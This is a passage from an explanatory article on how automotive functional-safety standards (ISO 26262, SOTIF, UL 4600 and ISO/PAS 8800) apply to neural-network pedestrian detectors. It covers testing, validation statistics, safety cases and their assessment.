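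The test with the adult executes every line of code, so statement coverage is 100%. Together, the three tests take both branches of every decision, including those inside the two max functions, so branch coverage is also 100%. The network gives the correct answer in all three tests, but it misses the wheelchair user and would make the car brake for a bollard.

A programmer who treated wide shapes differently would probably have written a separate branch for them, and a coverage tool would have reported that no test reached it. The network handles all shapes with the same three lines, so the tests would still run 100% of the lines even if the team replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

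Neuron coverage, the alternative suggested in the 2018 paper, does no better on the toy network, because the lorry alone activates both hidden units. In a large network, neuron coverage can at least reveal units that no test has activated, but a high score is weak evidence that the network is safe.

### Inspecting the unit

Part 6 also has people read the implementation, because a reader can notice mistakes that nobody thought to test. This would work on the toy network. Its formula reports a shape up to two metres tall as a person only if the shape is more than half a metre taller than it is wide, so a reviewer would soon ask whether it misses people in wheelchairs. Nobody can review millions of weights applied to brightness values in this way.

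Losing inspection matters more because it could have helped where the specification is incomplete. As Salay and Czarnecki remark, everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer who could follow a pedestrian detector's logic would spot flaws in it without a specification.

They therefore propose that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. Some models, such as small decision trees, are readable, but more capable models tend to be harder to interpret. For networks, they turn to tools that explain individual outputs, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that contributed most. They accept only explanations of what the network actually computed. Other tools learn to produce the reasons a person might give, which can sound convincing but be unrelated to the computation.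 Another option is software that checks mathematically whether a network always obeys a given rule, but somebody first has to write the rule.

### What Swedish engineers reported

Engineers in industry met the same problems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly workshops on neural networks for perception in a project that included the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon, and the research institute RISE. The researchers also reviewed the literature, starting from 14 papers and following citations in both directions, and surveyed practitioners outside the project.

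They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The requirements they single out include inspection and structural code coverage, two of the four discussed above. The agreement is useful but not fully independent, because the researchers presented findings from the literature at two of the workshops. The researchers acknowledge that the workshops were ad hoc and would be hard for others to replicate. The participants also came from one country's industry, although they included a large truck maker and a large carmaker.

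Borg and colleagues recommend learning from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation, and putting the network in a "safety cage", where other software monitors the network and steps in when it detects that the output may be unreliable. Salay and Czarnecki describe a similar design, in which a simple programmed rule takes over when the detector has low confidence and treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This helps when the detector is unsure, but not when it misses a person with high confidence.

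### Adding phases for machine learning

The more recent proposals keep ISO 26262 and add to it. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) add phases to the software life cycle for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. For each of these three phases, they define properties the result should have, such as robustness and interpretability, and suggest methods for achieving them. They rate the methods' effectiveness with a scheme inspired by IEC 61508. Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, whose *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) explains that more effective methods receive a higher ASIL.

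The concept addresses a gap in ISO/PAS 8800. Both publications point out that the document, whose Annex C contains the committee's own gap analysis, does not say how an AI system should achieve a given ASIL. According to CARIAD, development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, and one engineer reports that it helped them find "white spots" in their data.

But the proposal covers only ASIL A and B, so it would not be enough for a detector whose false alarms can cause a braking hazard rated ASIL D. The evidence of its success is also weak, because it consists of praise from Volkswagen employees on a Volkswagen group company's website. Better evidence would be a comparison showing that detectors developed with the higher-rated methods make fewer dangerous errors.

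### Extend Part 6, or start from something else?

The case for extending Part 6 is partly practical. Carmakers and suppliers already organise their work and contracts around ISO 26262, and their assessors know it. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) argues that its additions would fit easily into existing processes, and calls for monitoring after the start of production. Zafar and Kelly (2025), in *Unified AI-Product Lifecycle Based on Road-Vehicle Safety Standards*, respond to a lack of clear guidance by combining ISO 26262 with the two newer standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The case also rests on principle. Most Part 6 methods serve a purpose, such as making software easier to understand, and Salay and colleagues want the standard to require the purpose and leave the method open. The rule on substituting methods already allows this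 in part.

In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated". They say existing standards do not cover phases such as data preparation and training, although some IEC 61508 methods may still be relevant. They suggest relying on a safety case, which can cover matters beyond the scope of the standards. All three specialists are based in Norway, and two work on functional-safety standards. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

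The two sides differ mainly over whether careful development is good evidence of safe behaviour. Part 6 depends on the idea that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki keep this idea for machine learning, but say it can work only if developers overcome the lack of specifications and interpretability. They also describe the field's best practices as mostly undocumented and not yet agreed. Seven years later, *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, found that the standards it reviewed still prescribed no specific techniques for showing that a machine-learning process was rigorous enough.

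The sceptics have the better argument about the trained weights. A team can follow every added phase carefully and still produce a detector that misses wheelchair users, and only tests on suitable images will reveal the failure. The extenders are right about everything around the weights, because people can make ordinary mistakes in the training program, the labelling instructions and the software that runs the network. If a programming error shifts every box in the training images ten pixels to the left, a reviewer can find it by reading the code, which is the purpose of code review in Part 6. Tests may miss the error if it also shifted the boxes in the test images.

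## SOTIF: hazards that arise when nothing has broken

A code reviewer may find nothing wrong with a detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun. The camera is clean and correctly mounted, but glare has removed most of the contrast from its image. The processor applies the weights correctly, but the detector returns no bounding box for the pedestrian, so the car does not brake.

ISO 26262 assumes that a system working as intended is safe. ISO (2022) points this out in the introduction to ISO 21448, the standard for systems that can be hazardous even when they work as intended. The intended behaviour includes the built-in limits of the components, so a camera that loses contrast against the sun is still working as intended. A loose connector that blanked the image would be a fault covered by ISO 26262. The intended behaviour could also be defined as detecting pedestrians, which would make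 every miss a systematic fault. ISO accepts that this reading is possible, but considers that these shortcomings need measures of their own.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Work on it began in 2016. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a publicly available specification that concentrated on emergency braking and driver assistance. The full standard of 2022 covers every level of automation, up to cars that need no driver. It adds a clause on monitoring cars in use and mentions machine learning as an area where functional insufficiencies are particularly relevant. It excludes established functions, such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods. ISO decided in October 2025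 to revise the standard, and its committee began studying a working draft in July 2026.

### How low sun leads to a collision

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, if nobody thought to require detection of pedestrians against a low sun, or in performance, if the camera and network cannot meet that requirement. Either can go unnoticed for years, because it produces a wrong output only under a triggering condition, here a low sun behind a pedestrian. The wrong output then leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which fails to brake. Whether anyone gets hurt still depends on the car's speed and on whether the driver or the pedestrian reacts in time.

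SOTIF covers driver misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. If a driver who should be watching the road falls asleep, ISO calls this indirect misuse. The detector performs no worse, but nobody corrects its mistakes. Switching on a motorway function in a city is direct misuse and can itself be a triggering condition.

Engineers can look for triggering conditions by starting from a known weakness of a component and asking which situations would expose it, or by starting from road conditions and asking which components would perform poorly in them. The 2019 version mentions the rising sun for cameras and heavy woollen coats for ultrasonic sensors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the next step, which is to combine a triggering condition with a driving situation to get a test scenario, and set pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's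 behaviour in it.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Without a shared definition, two teams could report very different rates of hazardous behaviour from the same drives, for example if one counted every missed pedestrian and the other only those in the car's path.

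### Four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aims below follow the 2019 version, and the examples apply them to the pedestrian detector.

| Area | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, safe | A pedestrian crosses a dry road at noon | Keep or enlarge |
| 2. Known, unsafe | A pedestrian crosses with low sun behind them | Shrink by improving the function or restricting its use |
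| 3. Unknown, unsafe | A pedestrian carries a large mirror, and nobody has thought of testing this | Shrink as far as acceptable effort allows |
| 4. Unknown, safe | An odd situation that the car happens to handle well | None |

Engineers move a scenario from area 3 to area 2 by discovering it, and from area 2 to area 1 by changing the design. They can test known scenarios one by one. For unknown scenarios, the 2022 standard relies on statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

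### Changing the design

For low sun, the team could choose a camera that copes better with glare, or add a radar. It could also restrict the function. In one of ISO's examples, when the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car keeps running on radar and other sensors, with less authority to act. The system could also hand control back to the driver, provided the driver has time to take over.

After each change, the engineers update the specification and repeat the analysis, because a fix can create a new hazard. If the team lowers the confidence score at which the detector reports a person, the detector will find more pedestrians in glare, but the car will also brake more often when it doesn't need to. The 2019 version assigns no ASIL to SOTIF hazards, but developers may still use severity, exposure and controllability to adjust how much they test.

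Another of its examples is an emergency braking system whose radar mistakes manhole covers and drinks cans for obstacles. The engineers limit how hard or how long the car can brake, then eliminate every known trigger except a moving drinks can. They accept that one because they assume it is very rare, but the example includes no measured frequency to support this.

A low average is not enough, because the 2019 version also rules out any scenario in which a particular vehicle fails systematically. If a car fails to detect people at one west-facing crossing every sunny evening, the team cannot excuse this by citing millions of uneventful hours elsewhere.

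### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion sets how much risk may remain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that ISO 21448 mentions for choosing one. A developer can reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, match the safety of comparable existing systems, show that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or compare its risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. The standard also permits other principles.

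In the standard's example for unnecessary emergency braking, the system must not brake in error more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates the collision rate from accident statistics, dividing the number of such collisions in a year by the total distance driven.

The same approach works for a self-driving car, where no driver can compensate if the system misses a pedestrian. Suppose people in a country drive for 20 billion hours a year and seriously injure 2,000 pedestrians they failed to notice. That is one injury per 10 million hours. The developer applies a safety factor of ten, so the acceptance criterion becomes one such injury per 100 million hours.

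A validation target translates the criterion into a test result, such as a number of hours without a harmful event. If harmful events occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the formula from the proven-in-use argument gives e^(−*rt*) as the probability of seeing none in *t* hours. For 95% confidence, the developer wants a system at the limit or worse to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

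e^(−*rt*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

| Highest acceptable rate | Hours without an event | Time for 100 test cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 342 years |

Even a system that is safer than required can fail this test. If its true rate is half the acceptable one, 1.5 events are expected in 3/*r* hours, and the chance of seeing none is about 22%. A system ten times better than required still fails about a quarter of the time. The developer can plan in advance to tolerate one event, but the test then takes about 4.7/*r* hours. Accepting 63% confidence instead of 95% would cut the driving by two thirds, to 1/*r* hours, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass more than a third of the time.

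### Why an update can restart the count

If a harmful event occurs during the test, the developer cannot keep driving until the average improves. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this would give an unsafe system a greater chance of passing than the stated 5%. Depending on how severe the event could be, the developer has to change the system and begin a new test.

A voluntary update can also restart the count, for the same reason that retraining undermines a proven-in-use argument. With hand-written code, an engineer can often show that a change to the parking function doesn't affect emergency braking, and the 2019 version lets developers reduce retesting if they have a proper rationale. Developers have much less basis for such a rationale after retraining a detector.

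A carmaker with a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would accumulate 300 million hours in a year, exactly enough for the strictest row of the table. If it retrains the detector every three months and restarts the count each time, each version accumulates only 75 million hours. Even with no harmful events, that is only enough to support a claim of at most one harmful event per 25 million hours.

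Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on keeping part of the earlier evidence after a system changes. The method uses safe operation before the change to argue for safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a detector, because retraining can make it miss objects it used to detect.

### What simulation and sampling can save

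The easiest way to reduce the required test hours involves no simulation. Most missed detections hurt nobody, so a developer can count misses instead of injuries and set a correspondingly higher limit. Suppose that one missed pedestrian in ten is in the car's path, that one in five of those cannot get out of the way, and that half of the resulting collisions cause serious injury. Then one miss in a hundred leads to a serious injury (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01). The developer can therefore accept one miss per million hours instead of one injury per 100 million, and needs 3 million test hours without a miss instead of 300 million without an injury.

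The fractions need evidence too. If all the misses in low sun happen at crossings, where people are usually in the car's path, one in ten is far too optimistic. In winter, low sun also coincides with people walking to school and work, so multiplying the separate frequencies of low sun and pedestrians would underestimate how often they occur together. The standard requires developers to account for such dependence.

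Sampling scenarios avoids the driving time between relevant events. Suppose the developer allots a tenth of the permitted misses to low sun, or one per 10 million hours, and a car meets a pedestrian against low sun once every 100 hours. The detector is then allowed to miss one such pedestrian in 100,000, which the developer can show with about 300,000 encounters and no misses. Collecting those encounters on the road would take 30 million hours, but test tracks, recordings and simulation can supply them much faster.

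Test encounters have to resemble real ones. Three hundred thousand frames of the same few people at one crossing do not count as 300,000 independent trials, and a simulator that renders glare too mildly will not reproduce the misses that real glare causes. Engineers can replay recorded images through each new version of the detector, which makes updates somewhat easier to test. But after the point where the new version would have made the car brake, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

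Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce test driving. Splitting the acceptance criterion into fractions, as above, did best. They judged that virtual test driving was not ready for use and would need complete access to the system's software. They also had serious doubts about the validity of selecting routes with many difficult situations. None of the methods could fully replace driving on real roads. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but the negative conclusion is more credible because the supplier Continental, which funded the work, would benefit from less testing.

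Sampling does not help with area 3, because people can sample only from scenarios they have listed, and a simulator contains only what somebody modelled.

### The annex on machine learning

The standard's guidance on trained components is in Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning". This guidance took up about six pages in ISO's 2021 draft, and the full standard is now 181 pages long. The annex is informative, which means it gives advice but imposes no requirements.

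Its two-page predecessor in the 2019 version describes training as a process in which mistakes can enter at several steps. People collect data, label it, check the labels and train the network. They then test the network on the training data and again on data that others collected and labelled separately, because it may have learned coincidences, such as the link between pedestrians and zebra crossings. The guidance recommends analysing each step for possible bias and treating training programs as software tools that may need qualification under ISO 26262.

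This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many low-sun images are enough or what miss rate is acceptable. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) criticises the 2019 version for staying at the system level and giving almost no specific recommendations on collecting data. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended SOTIF to AI elements in much more detail. Even so, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, says the safety assurance that AI in critical systems requires is still not in place.

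### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer proposes the acceptance criterion, which determines how much testing the calculation requires. The standard defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", which does not produce a number. If the developer in the example had left out the safety factor of ten, the test would have needed 30 million hours instead of 300 million. The 2019 version also allows a developer to release a system that increases one risk if it reduces others enough to compensate. A carmaker could accept more injuries to pedestrians, who have no say in the decision, in return for fewer injuries to drivers.

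The developer must write down the criterion and the reasons for it so that an assessor can dispute them, and for some systems outsiders can too. Putze and colleagues report that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules on autonomous vehicles treat compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Even a competent auditor has no official figure to hold the developer to, but could still convert the criterion into an expected number of injuries. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, one injury per 100 million hours means three injured pedestrians a year, which is easier for the public to judge than an hourly rate.

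### Scenarios that nobody listed

Statistical testing on ordinary roads can expose a car to situations that its developers did not predict, but it will probably miss the rare ones. A situation that arises once in 100 million hours of driving has only a 3% chance of occurring in 3 million hours of testing, yet a fleet of a million customers' cars would meet it about three times a year. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore also calls for a safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of the conditions it was designed for.

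This is the main argument for monitoring cars after release, which the 2022 standard requires. Engineers compare what happens on the road with the risk they estimated beforehand, investigate incidents and correct the system if necessary. In its braking example, ISO notes that when a false alarm occurs after release, somebody still has to judge whether to take countermeasures, which can include a recall, even if the system met its validation target.

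Monitoring works better for false alarms than for misses. A car can record each time it brakes, but it cannot record a pedestrian it never detected unless another sensor or a later image reveals the person. False alarms are still hard to confirm. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, and their estimate depends on how they model everyone else's movements.

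Staged release limits the harm while a carmaker gathers evidence, though people near the first cars are still exposed to the risk, whether or not they know about the test. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 300 hours in the first year without a harmful event. The carmaker can then claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such events is below one in 100,000 hours. Expanding to a million cars at that point would be reckless, because a rate at that limit would mean 3,000 harmful events in the following year. Salako and Muhammad summarise work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of how long the cars will keep operating without a failure. The estimate draws on prior evidence as well as the hours driven, and it improves as safe operation continues.

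## UL 4600: a safety case in place of prescribed methods

A developer who has followed ISO 26262 and SOTIF has evidence that the brakes and computers do what their designers intended, and an estimate of how often the detector will fail in low sun. To run a driverless car, the developer still has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough, including when it breaks down, loses its network connection or meets a fire engine. UL 4600 contains criteria for judging that argument and lets the developer choose how to design and test the car.

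Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which publishes UL 4600, is an American non-profit that writes safety standards. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk at a UL event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The speaker ran Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of autonomous systems. Philip Koopman, the company's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the standard's lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from industry, insurance, government and universities approved the text, and UL published the 281-page standard on 1 April 2020.

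A second edition followed in March 2022. The third, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added trucks. It was still the latest edition in June 2026, although UL had originally expected to update the standard about once a year.

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver. From here on, the pedestrian detector is therefore part of a driverless taxi. The item is also larger than in ISO 26262, because it includes whatever else the taxi's safety depends on, such as maintenance, roadside infrastructure and support services.

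### Claims, arguments and evidence

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), two Edge Case Research engineers who presented the standard to a mining-safety group, describe a safety case as claims ("What does safe mean?"), arguments ("Why do we think it's safe?"), and evidence ("Where's the data?").

Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer has a lot of freedom to define what is acceptable in the safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass or fail criteria. A company could conform with a target that most people would find too lax, provided it argued for the target openly and well.

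UL 4600's definitions are broader than those of ISO 26262 in two ways. First, a loss can be damage to property or the environment, or the death of an animal, as well as an injury to a person. Second, the risk of the whole item has to be acceptable. Carmakers using ISO 26262 usually check each hazard separately, but 200 hazards that each kill one person per billion hours add up to a death every 5 million hours. UL 4600 "highly recommends" adding up the risks.

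Koopman and the law professor William Widen still think existing standards, including UL 4600, only partly cover what driverless cars can do wrong. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they cite 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A taxi that stops to avoid a crash can block a fire engine without malfunctioning or hitting anyone.

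### The lists of topics

Most of the document consists of requirements, each followed by a list of topics, which UL calls prompt elements, that the safety case should address. These range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt element has one of four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

A company can leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle, such as lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) if its taxis don't have it. But a company that wants to leave out snow because its taxis operate only in dry weather has to show that the taxis will stay off the road when snow is forecast, and that a taxi caught in a sudden snowfall can get its passengers to safety. A manufacturer of human-driven vehicles could leave much of this to the driver's judgement.

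The lists are also incomplete, as UL acknowledges. It expects design teams to add topics that matter for their own vehicle and roads, and describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

UL 4600 prescribes very little of the development process. The first edition of Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a hazard log, for example, but accepts any reasonable way of finding the hazards. The V-shaped process that structures ISO 26262 is optional.

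### One branch: the detector's training data

Suppose the taxi company claims that its service is acceptably safe in one city, by day and by night. One supporting claim is that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough. The 2019 voting draft required a claim about perception to include at least two figures, the rate of missed objects and the rate of false alarms, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Developers could add other measures.

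*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes a further claim, that the detector's training images should be well defined, representative of the environment where the system will operate, and up to date.

**Claim.** The training images represent the pedestrians whom the taxi will meet.

**Argument.** The company recorded the images on the streets where the taxi will drive, and every type of pedestrian is at least as common in the images as on those streets.

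**Evidence.** A street survey found that 0.3% of pedestrians, by day and by night, use a wheelchair. Of the 200,000 pedestrians in the training images, 800 (0.4%) use one.

The evidence supports the claim until somebody separates the images by time of day:

| | Pedestrians in the images | Wheelchair users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 160,000 | 780 | 0.49% |
| Night | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Total | 200,000 | 800 | 0.40% |

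At night, wheelchair users are one-sixth as common in the images as on the streets. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater, a reason to think a claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. The company can collect more night images, or narrow the top claim and run the taxis only by day until it has them.

Another defeater is more serious because it remains even if the company corrects the table. Training does little to correct errors on rare groups, so the detector can miss wheelchair users even when the data are perfectly representative. The argument would then fail even though its claim about the data is true. The company needs to claim instead that the detector reliably finds each type of pedestrian, and it needs different evidence for this. If the detector misses none of 3,000 wheelchair users in a fair test at night, the company can say with 95% confidence that the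 detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them under those conditions.

As a precaution in the templates, the team can label difficult cases by the hazard they relate to, so that the data stays traceable, and leave those labels out of training.

The claim that the data are up to date can also become false later. If a rental firm introduces a new kind of scooter, the images no longer cover everything the taxi encounters. UL 4600 therefore has developers define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold on the road. The company might track how often the taxi's laser sensor finds a person-sized moving object that the camera detector has not reported. When the figure exceeds a set limit, engineers look for the cause and correct the data, the vehicle or the safety case.

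### Where a number can come from

Since UL 4600 has no risk target, developers have to find one elsewhere. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska did so for driverless freight trains. In earlier work with the standard, they had concluded that certifying such trains was feasible, but that a real certification would also need a risk calculation. Their target, taken from research on railway safety levels, is that the system may overlook an obstacle on the track at most once in 10 million hours.

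From published performance data, they concluded that a single neural network could not achieve this. Their design pairs a network with a conventional image-processing program, and the train treats the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Fog can blind both cameras at once, so they need a statistical test to check that the errors are independent. With three such pairs, the calculated rate meets the target for trains at up to 120 km/h.

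To estimate what the network might systematically overlook, the researchers propose sorting the images it recognises as obstacles into classes, then drawing random obstacle images from a database until every class has appeared at least once. With 100 equally common classes, this takes about 520 images on average. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the engineers retrain the network and start again. The method depends on the database, though, and cannot reveal a kind of obstacle that nobody photographed. The taxi company had the same problem with its images.

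This is a fairly complete example of what UL 4600 leaves to the developer. The researchers had to choose the target, invent part of the test and defend the assumptions. An assessor would have to be able to follow their reasoning on each.

### Two checks and a private sign-off

A company establishes conformance through a self-assessment and an independent assessment. In the first edition, the team's own experts examined the safety case's technical substance. The independent assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and whether each claim was linked to its evidence, as Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. For the taxi, the assessor would have confirmed that there was a claim about training data and that a survey supported it, but might not have asked about the night images.

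The second edition gave the assessor a larger role. Koopman, who also wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explained when the edition appeared that the development team still creates and vets its own safety case, but the independent organisation now examines both the case's form and its technical substance. This is a considerable improvement, because a complete and well-organised argument can still be wrong.

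The assessor may still be an employee, as under ISO 26262, provided they are at arm's length from the developers. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm instead. IEC 61508 is stricter at its higher safety levels. Intertek (2026), one of the firms Koopman suggests, explains that the assessor must then be independent of the development organisation, to guard against a team's tendency to confirm its own beliefs. Intertek sells such assessments, but its reasoning is sound.

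Outsiders learn almost nothing about the result. UL issues no certificate, and a company need not announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that a company is finished once the independent assessor approves, and that nobody outside the process hears about it. The assessment report describes how far the company has met the requirements, but not what the safety case contains. The company does not have to show the case to the public or to anyone else besides the assessor.

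Companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy, since a full safety case would reveal much about how the vehicle works. But it makes the company's freedom to define "safe" harder to accept, because passengers and pedestrians bear the risk and can't find out what level of risk the company considered acceptable.

### Compared with tailoring

Under UL 4600, the team that replaced code coverage with dataset coverage can argue from the start that its images test the detector adequately. ISO 26262 required the team to explain why it had not met the requirement for code coverage, which was never a suitable measure for a neural network.

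*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, recommends a similar change for mobile robots and other machines. The rules that tie measures to an integrity level do not cover machine learning in safety functions, so the project proposes that developers choose measures case by case and argue that they are sufficient.

UL 4600 gives the assessor more to evaluate than ISO 26262 does. A reviewer of a tailored ISO 26262 project can start from the standard's list, see which requirement the team has not met, and concentrate on the rationale. UL 4600 lists topics instead, so the assessor has to judge whether the whole treatment of each topic is convincing. Two assessors could reasonably disagree, with no prescribed method to settle the matter. An assessor who knows little about machine learning is at an even greater disadvantage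 under UL 4600 than under ISO 26262.

Koopman expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or the American military's system-safety standard within the UL 4600 framework, although neither is compulsory. A team's rationale for tailoring the standard then becomes one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

### The Nimrod safety case

A team that has to argue that its car is safe starts with the conclusion and will naturally look for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The team's employer also wants to launch, and the engineers have little to gain from finding that the night images are inadequate. A long safety case can hide the bias because readers may assume that somebody has checked its hundreds of pages.

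In the worst known example, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably touched a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, should have identified this danger.

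The review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Drawing up the case became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without properly checking it, and the customer did not stop it either.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main dangers. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for risks instead of setting out to prove safety.

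UL 4600 partly protects against the same failure. Its lists come from outside the team, so they can include dangers that the team would prefer not to think about. The assessor must now examine the substance of the safety case, and developers must keep comparing the case with what happens on the road.

The lists are the weakest of these protections, since a team can tick off hundreds of topics without thinking about them. Road data are better because they can contradict the team's beliefs. But the Nimrod's 30 years in service also provided field data, which misled people by making a rare danger look like no danger. An indicator is of little use unless it tests a particular assumption. For the Nimrod, it could have been the number of fuel leaks near hot pipes. The taxi company could compare the number of wheelchair users the detector reports at night with the number expected from the survey.

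### ISO/TS 5083 and the companies behind UL 4600

UL 4600 helps people judge a safety case but gives limited guidance on producing the evidence. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, combine it with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on designing and testing automated driving systems. In their scheme, UL 4600 provides the structure of claims, arguments and evidence for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. ISO/TS 5083 adds system-level design principles, risk criteria, validation measures and monitoring after release. ISO 26262 still covers faults, and SOTIF still covers functional insufficiencies. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also uses UL 4600 for the overarching safety case and leaves the detailed work to other standards.

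This division would help the taxi company with the missing risk target, since ISO/TS 5083 deals with risk criteria. The company would still have to choose and defend the figure.

It is easier to find out which companies support UL 4600 than which ones follow it. Fratrik and Nneji listed Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit among its supporters in 2020, along with several insurers. Argo AI has since closed, and Uber sold its unit to Aurora. Support can mean little more than helping to write the standard or approving of its aims. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and summarises its approach, but this does not mean that Waymo conforms to it.

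Even a public statement of conformance would be hard to interpret without the safety case, because each company defines "safe" in its own case. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, asks whether conformance to safety standards should remain optional. He ranks who decides what is "safe enough", and on what data, as the most important ethical issue in deploying autonomous vehicles.

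## ISO/PAS 8800: the committee's own adaptation for AI

UL 4600 requires the taxi company to argue that its training images are good enough, but gives little guidance on producing the evidence. The ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 published such guidance in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The specification adapts both standards to the parts of a car that use AI. Developers deal with malfunctions of these parts by tailoring or extending clauses of ISO 26262, and with functional insufficiencies by extending the methods of ISO 21448.

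Before ISO/PAS 8800, every carmaker had to work out its own way of adapting functional-safety standards to neural networks and defend it to its own reviewers. The document provides shared terms, an order of work and a set of requirements, but it does not set a level of performance that counts as safe.

### Which standard governs which part

The specification divides AI into nested units. An AI model is the trained part, such as the pedestrian network with its weights. An AI component is either a model or the processing before or after it. An AI system contains one or more components and delivers a result to the rest of the car. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, use these units to divide a battery estimator between the standards. The same division works for emergency braking:

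| Part of the car | Unit | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| The whole emergency braking function | Item | ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for insufficiencies |
| Pedestrian detection, from camera image to list of people | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The trained network | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The program that resizes the images | AI component without a model | ISO 26262 |
| The brake controller | Element outside the AI system | ISO 26262 |

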